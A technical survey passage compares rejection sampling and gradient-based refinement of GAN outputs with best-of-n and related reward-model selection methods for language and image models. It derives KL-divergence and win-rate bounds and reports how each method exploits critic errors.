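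On the 25-cluster grid, 98% of points were good with DDLS, compared with 90% for DRS. This comparison may favor DDLS because its test may have used wider clusters. The DRS figure matches that of Azadi and colleagues, whose clusters had a standard deviation of 0.05, but Che and colleagues describe clusters with a standard deviation of 0.1. A good point must lie within four standard deviations of a center, so the limit would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. In Che and colleagues' test, the earth mover's distance, which reflects how far the generated points would have to move to match the real ones, fell from 0.043 to 0.036.

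### Modes that the generator lacks

DDLS left the average number of clusters with at least one good point unchanged at 24.8. It can make a rare kind of image more common, but it can't restore a kind that the generator never produces. For example, if no latent vector produces a bird, DDLS can't find one that does. The proof therefore assumes that the generator and the data cover the same images.

As a partial remedy, Che and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the generator's output and letting the chain adjust that noise too. This can move an image that lies slightly off the data distribution onto it, but the adjustments are too small to turn an image of a dog into one of a bird.

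Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2021), in *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs*, avoid density ratios because, as Azadi and colleagues had noted, these are a problem when generated and real images barely overlap. They train another network to assign a weight to each latent vector, so that the reweighted output moves closer to the data in Wasserstein distance, the theoretical version of the earth mover's distance. A program can then reject a poor latent before running the generator or the discriminator. They report that this matched earlier methods with about one-fifteenth of the computation. They limit the weights because the network could otherwise concentrate on a few latents and lose variety. Their method can't add missing modes either, since it only reweights what the generator makes.

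### Climbing the score from a starting point

Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*, had already used gradients to improve a GAN's samples. Discriminator optimal transport (DOT) starts from a latent $z_0$ and looks for the z that minimizes

$$\|z - z_0\| - \frac{1}{k}D(G(z))$$

Here D is the discriminator's raw score, and k is an estimate of the steepest rate at which that score changes. The first term penalizes the latent's distance from its starting point, so the latent moves only while the score, divided by k, rises faster than the distance. DOT adds no random noise, and 10 or 20 steps were enough in the main CIFAR-10 experiments.

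The formula comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the least total distance. Under ideal conditions, it moves each generated sample to its proper place in the data distribution. Che and colleagues object that the discriminator's score may not determine that place. Suppose all generated samples lie at −1 on a line, and all real data lie at some positive point a. The ideal score for this kind of GAN is D(x) = x, whatever a is. With k = 1, Tanaka's expression equals 1 at every point to the right of −1, so it doesn't determine where a sample should stop. DDLS has the same problem when it uses a score of this kind, and Che and colleagues present that version only as an approximation.

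Tanaka showed why samples should stay close to their starting points. On the 25-cluster grid, only increasing the discriminator's score produced tidy-looking points that were too concentrated around the cluster centers. On images, even DOT failed when it changed the pixels directly, adding what looked like meaningless noise, similar to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to fool a classifier). Changing the latent vector instead cleaned up the images and kept their shapes. For normally distributed latents, the algorithm also adjusts each gradient to keep the latent's length close to that of a typical draw. Without this adjustment, images sometimes looked better, but the Inception Score and FID got worse.

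With these safeguards, one GAN's Inception Score on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.85 to 8.50, and its FID fell from 21.53 to 19.71. On ImageNet, Inception Scores rose by only about 0.3 to 1.2 across four trials. DDLS raised the ImageNet score by 3.4, but it started from a different GAN.

Liu, Kothari and Alahi (2019), in *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks*, used gradients to change the output of one of the generator's middle layers. They stopped when the discriminator's output passed a threshold, such as its median output for real images. Changing a middle layer's output is a compromise between changing pixels, which takes many steps, and changing z, which restricts the result to images the generator already makes. In a test with eight unevenly sized clusters, the method recovered clusters that the generator had missed, which DDLS can't do.

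The extra freedom also takes samples into regions where the discriminator is unreliable. Liu and colleagues note that the discriminator was trained to assess the generator's usual output, so it may be wrong about other samples. They add that the density ratio can also mislead, because it becomes very large wherever the generator almost never produces samples, even if real images are very rare there too. They therefore alternate between refining samples and retraining the discriminator to distinguish the refined samples from real ones. A final Metropolis–Hastings step can reject some of the refined samples.

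### Why gradients find a critic's errors quickly

Random sampling can exploit an error in the critic only by drawing a sample that triggers the error. If such samples make up one in a million of the generator's outputs, 1,000 draws have about a 0.1% chance of including one. A gradient gives a direction for changing every coordinate of the latent at once to raise the score, so the search can reach very rare samples in a few steps if the score rises along the way.

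In the earlier case, where the score rises by 1 per unit in one direction, the best of 1,000 random draws scores about 3.2 on average, and the best of a million scores about 4.9. Gradient ascent reaches a score of 10 by moving ten units, but a random draw has less than one chance in $10^{23}$ of scoring that high. The critic's training data almost certainly included nothing like the sample that gradient ascent finds, so training has not corrected the critic's score for it.

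DDLS also uses gradients, but its average score in this example is only 1, because the prior and the noise balance the pull of the logit. Gradients make the search faster, and the target distribution determines how far it goes. Limiting the latent's length would be a weaker safeguard. A typical latent with 128 coordinates has a length of about 11.3, so a search could score 11.3 just by rotating it to point in the favored direction.

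### Optimizing the input noise of newer image models

In a diffusion model, the starting noise is the latent vector, and some newer versions produce an image in one step. Researchers now search for noise that produces images a reward model scores highly. Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) write the target as a distribution proportional to $p_0(z)\,e^{r(G(z))/\lambda}$ in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*. This is the DDLS distribution with a reward r in place of the discriminator's logit and a constant λ that sets how strongly the reward counts.

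*ORIGEN* (Min, Choi and colleagues, 2025) samples from this kind of distribution with nearly the same Langevin step. Its reward measures whether objects in an image face a requested direction. On 1,000 single-object test cases, 85.4% of results came within 22.5 degrees of that direction, compared with 79.6% for gradient ascent with a penalty on the latent's length. Langevin sampling with adaptive step sizes reached 87.1%. Langevin sampling also scored higher than gradient ascent on PickScore, a reward model not used in the search (0.224 against 0.212). The accuracy figures are less independent because the same network measured direction in both the search and the evaluation.

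In *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, Hwang and Sung (2026) tested more directly whether optimization exploits the reward model. They used FLUX-schnell, a fast text-to-image model whose noise vector has 65,536 numbers, and ran 200 steps of gradient ascent on Aesthetic Score, a network that predicts how attractive people find an image. They then scored the results with other reward models trained on human preferences, including ImageReward.

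| Method | Aesthetic Score (target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.99 | 0.219 | 0.83 |
| Optimization without a regularizer | 7.01 | 0.213 | 0.41 |
| Penalty for departing from white noise | 7.13 | 0.220 | 0.75 |
| Hwang and Sung's method | 8.91 | 0.220 | 0.85 |

Without a regularizer, the target score rose by about 1 while ImageReward fell by half. The penalty in the third row comes from *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025), which found that optimized noise often drifts from the normal distribution and that image quality declines.

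Hwang and Sung replaced the penalty with a strict constraint that serves as the latent prior. They split the noise vector into frequencies, because no frequency should dominate in white noise, and grouped the frequencies into blocks of 16. In each block, the magnitudes must sum to about 14.2 and their squares to 16, which are the averages for true white noise. At every step, the program replaces both the gradient and the latent with the nearest vectors that meet these conditions. When they loosened the constraint by using blocks of 32,768, PickScore fell to 0.211, below its value without optimization. This supports their view that the constraint protects quality. But the other reward models were also trained on human preferences, so they could share some of Aesthetic Score's errors.

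In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that constraining the noise isn't enough, because a tiny change in it can produce a very different image. When they asked for a picture of a fly and optimized Aesthetic Score with an earlier method that regularizes the noise, the result scored well but didn't show a fly. Their method, MIRA, penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved from the one the original noise would give. In a study, 100 participants preferred its images to the earlier method's in 80% of comparisons. This doesn't refute Hwang and Sung, who used a different image model and a stricter constraint.

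Zhai and colleagues also argue that best-of-n is less prone to exploitation than gradient search, but less able to find rare images with high scores. When both methods ran for the same time and targeted Aesthetic Score, MIRA won only 53% of its comparisons with best-of-50.

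## How does best-of-n sampling choose with a reward model?

Best-of-n needs only the critic's scores for finished samples, not its gradients. A program draws n responses to a prompt independently from the base distribution and returns the one the reward model scores highest. This takes about n times as much computation as generating one response, plus the scoring.

The simplest use is to rerank a deployed model's responses and show the user only the highest-scoring one. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that this doesn't require training the language model. If people's preferences change, developers only have to update the reward model.

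Developers also use the winners as training data for a later round of fine-tuning. Lambert says they can keep either the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. In his example with five prompts and four responses to each, keeping the five highest-scoring responses selects two for one prompt and none for another. Selecting across prompts is risky because scores for different prompts are not on a common scale. Lambert also suggests training a copy of the model on randomly chosen responses as a control. If the copy does just as well, the reward model or the sampled responses provided no useful signal.

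### The output distribution

Let u be a response's score quantile, the share of the base distribution's responses that score no higher. If no two responses have the same score, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 before selection. The best of n draws has a quantile of at most u only if all n draws do, which has probability $u^n$. The derivative of this is the density of the winner's quantile, $n u^{n-1}$. With p for the base distribution and $q_n$ for the output of best-of-n, this gives

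$$q_n(y) = n\,u(y)^{n-1}\,p(y)$$

With n = 16, a response with the highest reward becomes 16 times as likely, and one with the median reward becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Responses above roughly the 83rd percentile of reward become more likely, and the rest become less likely. For any n, the largest increase in likelihood is a factor of n.

The scores enter this formula only through u, so only their ranking matters. Multiplying every score by ten, or replacing each with its exponential, does not change the result. This suits a critic trained on comparisons, because preference judgments typically determine a reward only up to transformations that preserve the ranking, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) argue in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons also determine the differences between scores,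 but only if the formula describes people's choices correctly.

### KL divergence

With this density ratio, the KL divergence is

$$KL = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right)\right] = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$$

The winner's quantile has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the remaining average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = -\frac{1}{n}$$

and therefore

$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

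| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average quantile of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 99.99% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

Once n is large, each doubling of n adds only about 0.69 nats, so going from 8 to 10 nats takes more than seven times as many samples.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation treats u as continuous, which assumes that the same response never appears twice among the n draws. But text is discrete, and on some prompts a language model often gives the same response more than once. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that for discrete outputs the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence. Many earlier papers had used it as the exact value.

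The bound can be far too high. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, and the reward model always prefers the correct answer. Best-of-n is wrong only if all n draws are wrong, which has probability $1/2^n$. The probability of the correct answer can at most double, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound at n = 60,000 is 10 nats.

The error arises because the continuous formula treats different points on the quantile scale as different outcomes, even when they belong to the same response. For example, a response with probability 0.5 occupies half of the scale, and the formula counts a preference for the upper end of that range over the lower end. Averaging the density over each response's range removes this preference and can only lower the KL divergence.

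If no response has a probability above δ, the formula's value is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For n = 16 and δ = $10^{-6}$, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. Gui and colleagues consider the error negligible because a language model has so many possible responses. That is reasonable for long answers but not for short factual ones. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula's value was clearly too high at around n = 20.

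They also propose estimating the divergence from ε, the base probability of the response that best-of-n returned. A simple version is

$$\ln \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

The numerator is the probability that this response appears at least once in n draws, so it is an upper bound on the probability that best-of-n returns it. A refined version followed the true divergence closely in the examples, although single estimates can vary a lot when a rare, high-scoring response appears in some batches but not others.

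Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n moved from the base distribution, which makes best-of-n look worse than it is. Some later theoretical work, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), explicitly uses the formula as a bound.

### The best win rate for a given KL divergence

The win rate is the probability that a selected response scores higher than one drawn from the base distribution, with ties counting as half a win. Suppose we make n + 1 draws, using n for best-of-n and one as the base response. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), the same as the winner's average quantile in the table. Beirami and colleagues showed that this too is an upper bound for discrete outputs. In the yes-or-no example, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because a draw from the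 base distribution ties half the time.

Gui and colleagues asked which distribution has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Their answer is

$$q^*(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{c\,u(y)}$$

where c sets the strength of selection. This is a case of exponential tilting, which reweights the base distribution by the exponential of a multiple of a score. Here the score is the quantile u.

Best-of-n uses a power of u instead of an exponential, but the results are almost the same. The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n reaches 66.7% and the best possible at the same KL divergence is about 67.6%. At n = 16, the gap is about 0.01 percentage points.

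The theorem assumes that the same score is used to select the response and to judge it, so it doesn't establish how often people would prefer the selected response. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers a learned reward model that differs from the true reward. Among methods that only draw and score responses, best-of-n is still optimal for the true win rate up to a logarithmic factor, but it is not optimal for the average true reward. The two goals differ because a win rate counts narrow and large wins equally. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale.

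Best-of-n can need more draws than another method with the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues compared it with a rule that keeps drawing until a response reaches a fixed score. If a share w of responses qualifies, this rule takes 1/w draws on average, its KL divergence is ln(1/w), and its win rate is 1 − w/2. At the same KL divergence as best-of-16, the threshold rule wins 92.0% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, but needs only about 6 draws on average. With an average of 16 draws, it wins 96.9% of the time, but its KL divergence is 2.77 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The threshold rule might therefore suit someone short of computing power, but best-of-n is the better choice for staying close to the base model.

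### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Fine-tuning can remove the need to draw n responses for every request. Gui and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They drew eight responses to each prompt and kept the best and the worst.

Training the model only to reproduce the best responses gave a marginal improvement. Training it to widen the gap in probability between the best and worst responses worked better, but the model could do this by making both less likely. It then tended to move probability to very long responses. The BoNBoN method combines the two objectives and uses the formula for the best-of-n distribution to determine how wide the gap should be.

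In experiments, BoNBoN changed a model's responses much less than two other methods did at similar win rates. The other methods were direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and a related method called IPO. In some cases, they made responses nearly twice as long as the originals. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes in length well, so a low value doesn't guarantee that a model's other behavior has stayed the same.

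### Softer selection

Best-of-n can adjust the strength of selection only by changing n, and it always trusts the top score completely. Soft best-of-n, introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), draws n candidates and then picks one at random, with candidate i having the probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

Suppose three candidates score 1, 2 and 3. With λ = 1, their chances of being chosen are 9%, 24% and 67%. With λ = 3, the top candidate's chance rises to 95%. At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, so the output follows the base distribution. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The original paper defines λ the other way around, so that small values mean strong selection.

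Unlike best-of-n, this method depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. Adding a constant to every score still has no effect.

If λ stays fixed while n grows, the output approaches the exponentially tilted distribution

$$q_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the ideal result of standard RLHF training, which maximizes the average score minus a penalty of 1/λ times the KL divergence. Nobody can sample from it directly with a language model, because computing Z means adding up terms for every possible response. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the method's output and this target shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

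Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, object that soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, n and λ, and propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one response, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples.

With N for the Poisson number, the winner's quantile is at most u with probability

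$$u\,\mathbb{E}\left[u^{N}\right] = u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$$

and its density is the derivative, $(\mu u + 1)e^{\mu(u-1)}$. The exponential factor explains why the method resembles exponential tilting. For scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, Khalaf and colleagues compared it with exact tilting at the same average score. In their numerical check, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base distribution was never more than 0.007 nats higher. For comparison, ordinary best-of-2 exceeds exact tilting by about 0.02 nats.

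Best-of-Poisson closely approximates standard RLHF only when the reward model's own scores are roughly uniform. Replacing each score with its quantile makes any continuous distribution of scores uniform, but Best-of-Poisson then approximates tilting by quantile, not by the original score. Tilting by a score with no upper limit can multiply the probability of a rare response by any amount, while Best-of-Poisson multiplies it by at most μ + 1.

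### A true accept–reject rule for reward scores

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, use rejection sampling in the statistical sense to choose training data. Their method, RSO, aims at the tilted distribution above, with β in place of 1/λ. As in DRS, the rule divides each response's density ratio by the largest one. This cancels the unknown Z, so with $r_{max}$ for the highest score, the acceptance probability is

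$$a(y) = e^{(r(y) - r_{max})/\beta}$$

With β = 0.5, the rule always accepts the highest-scoring response and has a 13.5% chance of accepting one that scores a point lower. As β approaches 0, the rule keeps only the top-scoring responses, and when β is very large, it accepts every response.

RSO draws 64 candidates and goes through them repeatedly until it has accepted eight. After each pass, it removes the accepted candidates and recalculates the highest score among the rest. Because the pool is finite, the accepted responses only approximate the target distribution. The reward model then compares the accepted responses in pairs, and the language model trains on the results.

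Liu and colleagues tested RSO with a 770-million-parameter language model and an 11-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows how often another language model, PaLM 2-L, preferred the trained model's response to a reference text. All three rows use DPO's training objective.

| Source of the training pairs | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human preference data | 67.7% | 24.0% |
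| The model's own samples, unselected | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% |

For dialogue, nearly all the gain came from training on the model's own samples, and the accept–reject rule added only 1.4 points. Human raters saw a larger benefit when choosing among the three systems. They picked RSO for 48% of summaries and 31% of dialogues, compared with 10% and 22% for unselected samples.

For summaries, training on all 64 candidates without selection reached only 68.8%, so the extra samples alone don't explain RSO's advantage. A knockout tournament among the 64, which also favors high scores, reached 71.1%, close to RSO.

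Liu and colleagues also tried β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the summaries, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate according to the reward model. Keeping some lower-scoring responses therefore produced better training data than keeping only the top eight, even as measured by the reward model that had scored them.

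## Are the two kinds of selection the same operation?

The acceptance rule in RSO, $e^{(r(y) - r_{max})/\beta}$, becomes the DRS rule if β is 1 and the discriminator's logit replaces the reward. Both rules target an exponentially tilted version of the base distribution, as do MH-GAN and DDLS. Best-of-n differs from these methods in that its output may be close to a tilted distribution, but which one depends on n.

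### One formula for both critics

For a base distribution p, standard RLHF training looks for the output distribution q that maximizes

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[s(y)] - \beta\,KL(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here s is the critic's score and β sets the weight of the penalty. Let q* be the tilted distribution $p(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}/Z$. Solving this definition for the score gives $s(y) = \beta \ln(q^*(y)/p(y)) + \beta \ln Z$, and putting that into J leaves

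$$J(q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,KL(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q equals q* and negative otherwise, so q* is the optimum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this result as an update of beliefs. The base distribution is the prior, and $e^{s/\beta}$ acts as the probability that a response counts as good. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the derivation assumes that the score is never positive. An accept–reject rule ensures this by subtracting the highest score from every score. It then keeps each response with the resulting probability, so the kept responses follow the posterior.

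The formula doesn't depend on where the score comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it both to human preferences and to automatic checks of correctness, and adds that many training algorithms optimize only an approximation of J. A discriminator's logit works too. If the discriminator is ideal, its logit is $\ln(p_{data}/p_g)$, and with β = 1 and the generator as the base distribution,

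$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_g(x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{q(x)}{p_g(x)}\right] = -KL(q \,\|\, p_{data})$$

In RLHF terms, DRS without its shift γ, the MH-GAN and DDLS all target the optimum of a reward problem in which the discriminator's logit is the reward and the KL penalty toward the generator has a weight of 1. With a perfect discriminator, the generator's density cancels and the optimal q is the data distribution. Otherwise, the optimum is the energy-based model that Che and colleagues derived.

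### Where the scale comes from

With an ideal discriminator, β = 1 is the right value because it recovers the data distribution. At β = 0.5, the formula squares every density ratio and overcorrects. In the earlier example of animal pictures, this would produce 6% dogs, 65% cats and 29% birds, while the real photographs are 45% dogs, 45% cats and 10% birds.

No value of β has this status for a reward model, although the two kinds of score look alike. A discriminator's logit is the log-odds that an image is real. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. Liu and colleagues, who proposed RSO, trained a model to compare two responses and defined a response's reward as the logit of its probability of beating a baseline response drawn at random from the language model.

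The two kinds of selection differ because a discriminator's log-odds give a density ratio, which determines how much more often an image should appear, whereas a preference probability doesn't determine this. If 73% of people prefer one summary to another, the reward gap is 1, and β = 1 would multiply the preferred summary's relative frequency by e, or about 2.7. The preference data don't show that 2.7 is a better factor than 2 or 20.

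Developers therefore must choose β. The RSO paper recommends a small β if the reward model is accurate and robust and a larger one otherwise, and in practice picks the value by validation. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, used 128 math problems to find a β at which their sampler accepted about half of its proposals. This gave β = 1 for a reward model trained on math and β = 0.5 for a general one. They chose that acceptance rate to help the sampler explore well, not to reflect how far the reward model can be trusted.

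A score without a natural scale can be given one if samples from the target distribution are available. The discriminator of a Wasserstein GAN, for example, outputs a score that is not a probability, but Turner and colleagues could calibrate it in the same way as their other discriminators. On CIFAR-10, the GAN's Inception Score then rose from 3.07 to 3.14 with DRS and to 3.31 with the MH-GAN. An ordinary reward model can't be calibrated this way because there is no collection of responses from the tilted distribution, which isn't defined until someone chooses β.

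### A fixed target and a moving one

Once β and the critic are fixed, more computation brings an accept–reject sampler closer to the same target. In the MH-GAN, each additional step reduces the KL divergence between the chain's distribution and the target. Turner and colleagues compared discriminator scores before and after selection. Where the scores of real and generated images overlapped, selection made the distribution of generated scores similar to the real one. An accept–reject sampler is not meant to push scores higher than that, since some real images have middling scores.

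Soft best-of-n also approaches a fixed target if its temperature stays the same. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds how far the average score falls short of the target's when scores lie between 0 and 1. If R is the density ratio that the target gives to a response with the maximum score, the relative shortfall is at most

$$\frac{R - 1}{R - 1 + n}$$

For R = 4, this is 16% at n = 16 and 3% at n = 100. For scores without an upper limit, the paper proves only a slower rate, proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

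As n grows, ordinary best-of-n converges on the highest-scoring response. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) notes that the output distribution of best-of-n is not the optimum of J, but *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two are close for long outputs. These results are compatible because the proof matches n to the KL budget. For a response of m tokens (words or word fragments) and a budget of δ nats per token, this means $e^{m\delta}$ draws. A budget of 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens corresponds to about 22,000 draws.

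That proof treats tokens as independent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* allows each token to depend on earlier ones and calculates the remaining divergence per token for any β. The divergence vanishes at the β that corresponds to n, and this β shrinks as n grows. So best-of-n can approximate RLHF at every penalty strength, but each increase in n makes it approximate a different RLHF problem with a weaker penalty.

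Faria and Smith estimate how quickly this happens. If the base distribution's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, their approximation is

$$\beta^*(n) = \frac{\sigma}{b_n}, \qquad b_n = \sqrt{2 \ln n} - \frac{\ln \ln n + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2 \ln n}}$$

where $b_n$ is roughly how many standard deviations the best of n scores lies above the average. For σ = 1, β* is 0.62 at n = 16, 0.37 at n = 256 and 0.29 at n = 4,096. They acknowledge that the approximation rests on strong assumptions. It captures the average score better than the spread, since tilting a bell curve leaves its standard deviation at 1, while the best of 100 draws has a standard deviation of only about 0.43.

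They also built a sampler with a fixed target, called QAlign. It applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule to text. At each step, the program picks a random point in the current response, keeps the text before it, and asks the language model for a new ending. It accepts the new response y′ in place of y with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(r(y') - r(y))/\beta}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right)$$

The ratio of lengths corrects for the number of points at which the program could have cut each response. The language model's probabilities cancel, so the method also works with models that return only text.

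On grade-school math problems, with a reward model trained for the task and up to 4,096 solutions per problem, best-of-n at first had a lower error rate than QAlign. As the number of solutions grew, best-of-n's error rate began to rise, while QAlign's kept falling. With a general reward model, the rise began with fewer solutions. Averaged over five test sets with 1,024 solutions per problem, best-of-n answered 53.5% correctly and QAlign 67.1%. However, QAlign returns the most common answer in its chain, or for open-ended tasks the response most similar to the others. A plain majority vote with no reward model reached 62.3%, so much of the gap may come from voting rather than from QAlign's fixed target.

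*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can get worse once n is large, whereas a rejection rule with a fixed penalty does not.

### Four outputs and one error

To illustrate the difference, suppose a generator has four possible outputs, A, B, C and E, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. In the real data, A makes up 30%, B 45% and C 25%, and E never occurs because it is worthless. The true density ratios are 0.5, 1.5, about 2.8 and 0. The critic estimates the first three correctly but gives E a ratio of 4.

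Rejection sampling divides each ratio by the largest, 4, so it accepts E every time, C 69% of the time, B 37.5% and A 12.5%. The overall acceptance rate is 26%, or one accepted sample per 3.8 draws. Best-of-n instead returns E whenever E appears among the draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$.

| Selection | A | B | C | E | KL divergence from the base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
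| None | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Real data | 30% | 45% | 25% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Rejection sampling | 29% | 43% | 24% | 3.8% | 0.24 |
| Best-of-4 | 13% | 53% | 30% | 3.9% | 0.52 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.03% | 19% | 67% | 15% | 1.64 |
| Best-of-100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 63% | 3.14 |
| Best-of-16, perfect critic | 0.04% | 22% | 78% | 0% | 1.61 |

Rejection sampling fails by making E almost four times as common as it is in the generator's output. But E's share stays at 3.8% however long the sampling runs, and the rest of the output keeps nearly the right proportions. With best-of-n, E's share rises with every additional draw and approaches 100%.

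The last row shows a difference that remains even when the critic makes no errors. A perfect critic ranks E last, so best-of-16 practically never returns it. But best-of-16 also returns A only about once in 2,700 tries, though A is 30% of the real data. Best-of-n comes closest to the data at n = 2 or 3, with 23% A, 53% B and 25% C at n = 3, and its output gets further from the data as n increases beyond that.

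Whether losing A matters depends on the purpose. A set of images meant to resemble a photo collection needs A, but someone who wants one good answer to a question may not need it, provided that a higher score means a better answer. A higher density ratio doesn't mean a better sample, even when the ratio is exact. C has the highest true ratio because the generator makes too little of it, although B is nearly twice as common as C in the real data.

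The hard threshold that Azadi and colleagues tried on the grid of 25 clusters caused a similar loss of variety, at the same acceptance rate as DRS. With a fully trained discriminator, the threshold missed five clusters entirely. With a less trained one, it produced the highest share of good points of any method they tried, but those points came from only four clusters. Like best-of-n, a threshold keeps only the top of the ranking, though the two methods are not the same.

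### Sizes and ranks

Now suppose the critic gives E a ratio of 40 instead of 4. Best-of-n doesn't change, because E already ranked highest. Rejection sampling now returns E 29% of the time and needs about 29 draws per accepted sample, because the large ratio makes it reject nearly everything else. Best-of-29, which uses about the same number of draws, returns E 25% of the time.

Rejection sampling is therefore no safer than best-of-n for the same number of draws. It always accepts the output with the highest ratio, so that output's share equals its base probability times the average number of draws, or 0.01 × 28.6 = 0.286. For best-of-n the share is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is slightly less than 0.01 × n. In the original case, the critic's modest error protects the user of rejection sampling by keeping the number of draws small. If the critic's largest ratio is far too high, rejection sampling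 needs many draws, which makes it more likely to return the output with the worst error.

The fixed target still limits how often a Metropolis–Hastings chain returns E. If the chain starts from an ordinary generated sample and uses the critic with the ratio of 40, it returns E 9% of the time after 10 proposals and 28% after 100, and never more than 28.6%. Best-of-100 returns E 63% of the time.

When n is large, best-of-n is better than rejection sampling at filtering out errors that don't reach the top of the ranking. If the critic gives E a ratio of 2, E ranks above B but below C. Rejection sampling then returns E 2% of the time, however many samples are drawn. The rate for best-of-n peaks at 4.1% at n = 10 and falls to 0.005% at n = 100, where C is almost certain to be among the draws. But a larger n also makes best-of-n return the highest-scoring output more often, even if the critic overrated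 it.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the samples, while the MH-GAN depends on the ratios themselves. Squaring every ratio, for example, would change the MH-GAN's output but not the sample that best-of-n selects. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, which trains a model to imitate best-of-n, describes this insensitivity to scale as an advantage, because reinforcement learning is notoriously sensitive to the scale of rewards. Because it uses only ranks, best-of-n can use a badly calibrated discriminator as it is, but it discards any information about how much better one sample is than another.

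### Measuring both on one scale

Comparing the acceptance rate of one method with the n of another requires a common measure of selection pressure. The largest density ratio between output and base distribution provides one. If a rule accepts x with probability a(x) and its overall acceptance rate is $\bar{a}$, the lemma from Che and colleagues gives

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{a(x)}{\bar{a}} \le \frac{1}{\bar{a}}$$

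since no acceptance probability exceeds 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it can't exceed $\ln(1/\bar{a})$.

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the generator. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, use the same limit for any rule that picks one of n draws, including soft best-of-n and random choice. Rejection sampling with an acceptance rate of 1/n also has this limit.

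Some methods from earlier sections can now stand side by side:

| Method | Largest possible density ratio | Limit on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| DRS on ImageNet, keeping 14% of images | 7.1 | 1.97 |
| RSO, keeping 8 of 64 responses | 8 | 2.08 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 |
| Best-of-60,000 | 60,000 | 10.00 |

The best-of-n rows use the tighter KL formula from the previous section. The RSO row treats the output as one of the eight accepted responses, chosen at random. By this measure, DRS at its strictest setting applied about as much pressure as best-of-7. Experiments on reward models often use a far larger n, so best-of-n could look much more harmful than GAN selection simply because it applied more pressure.

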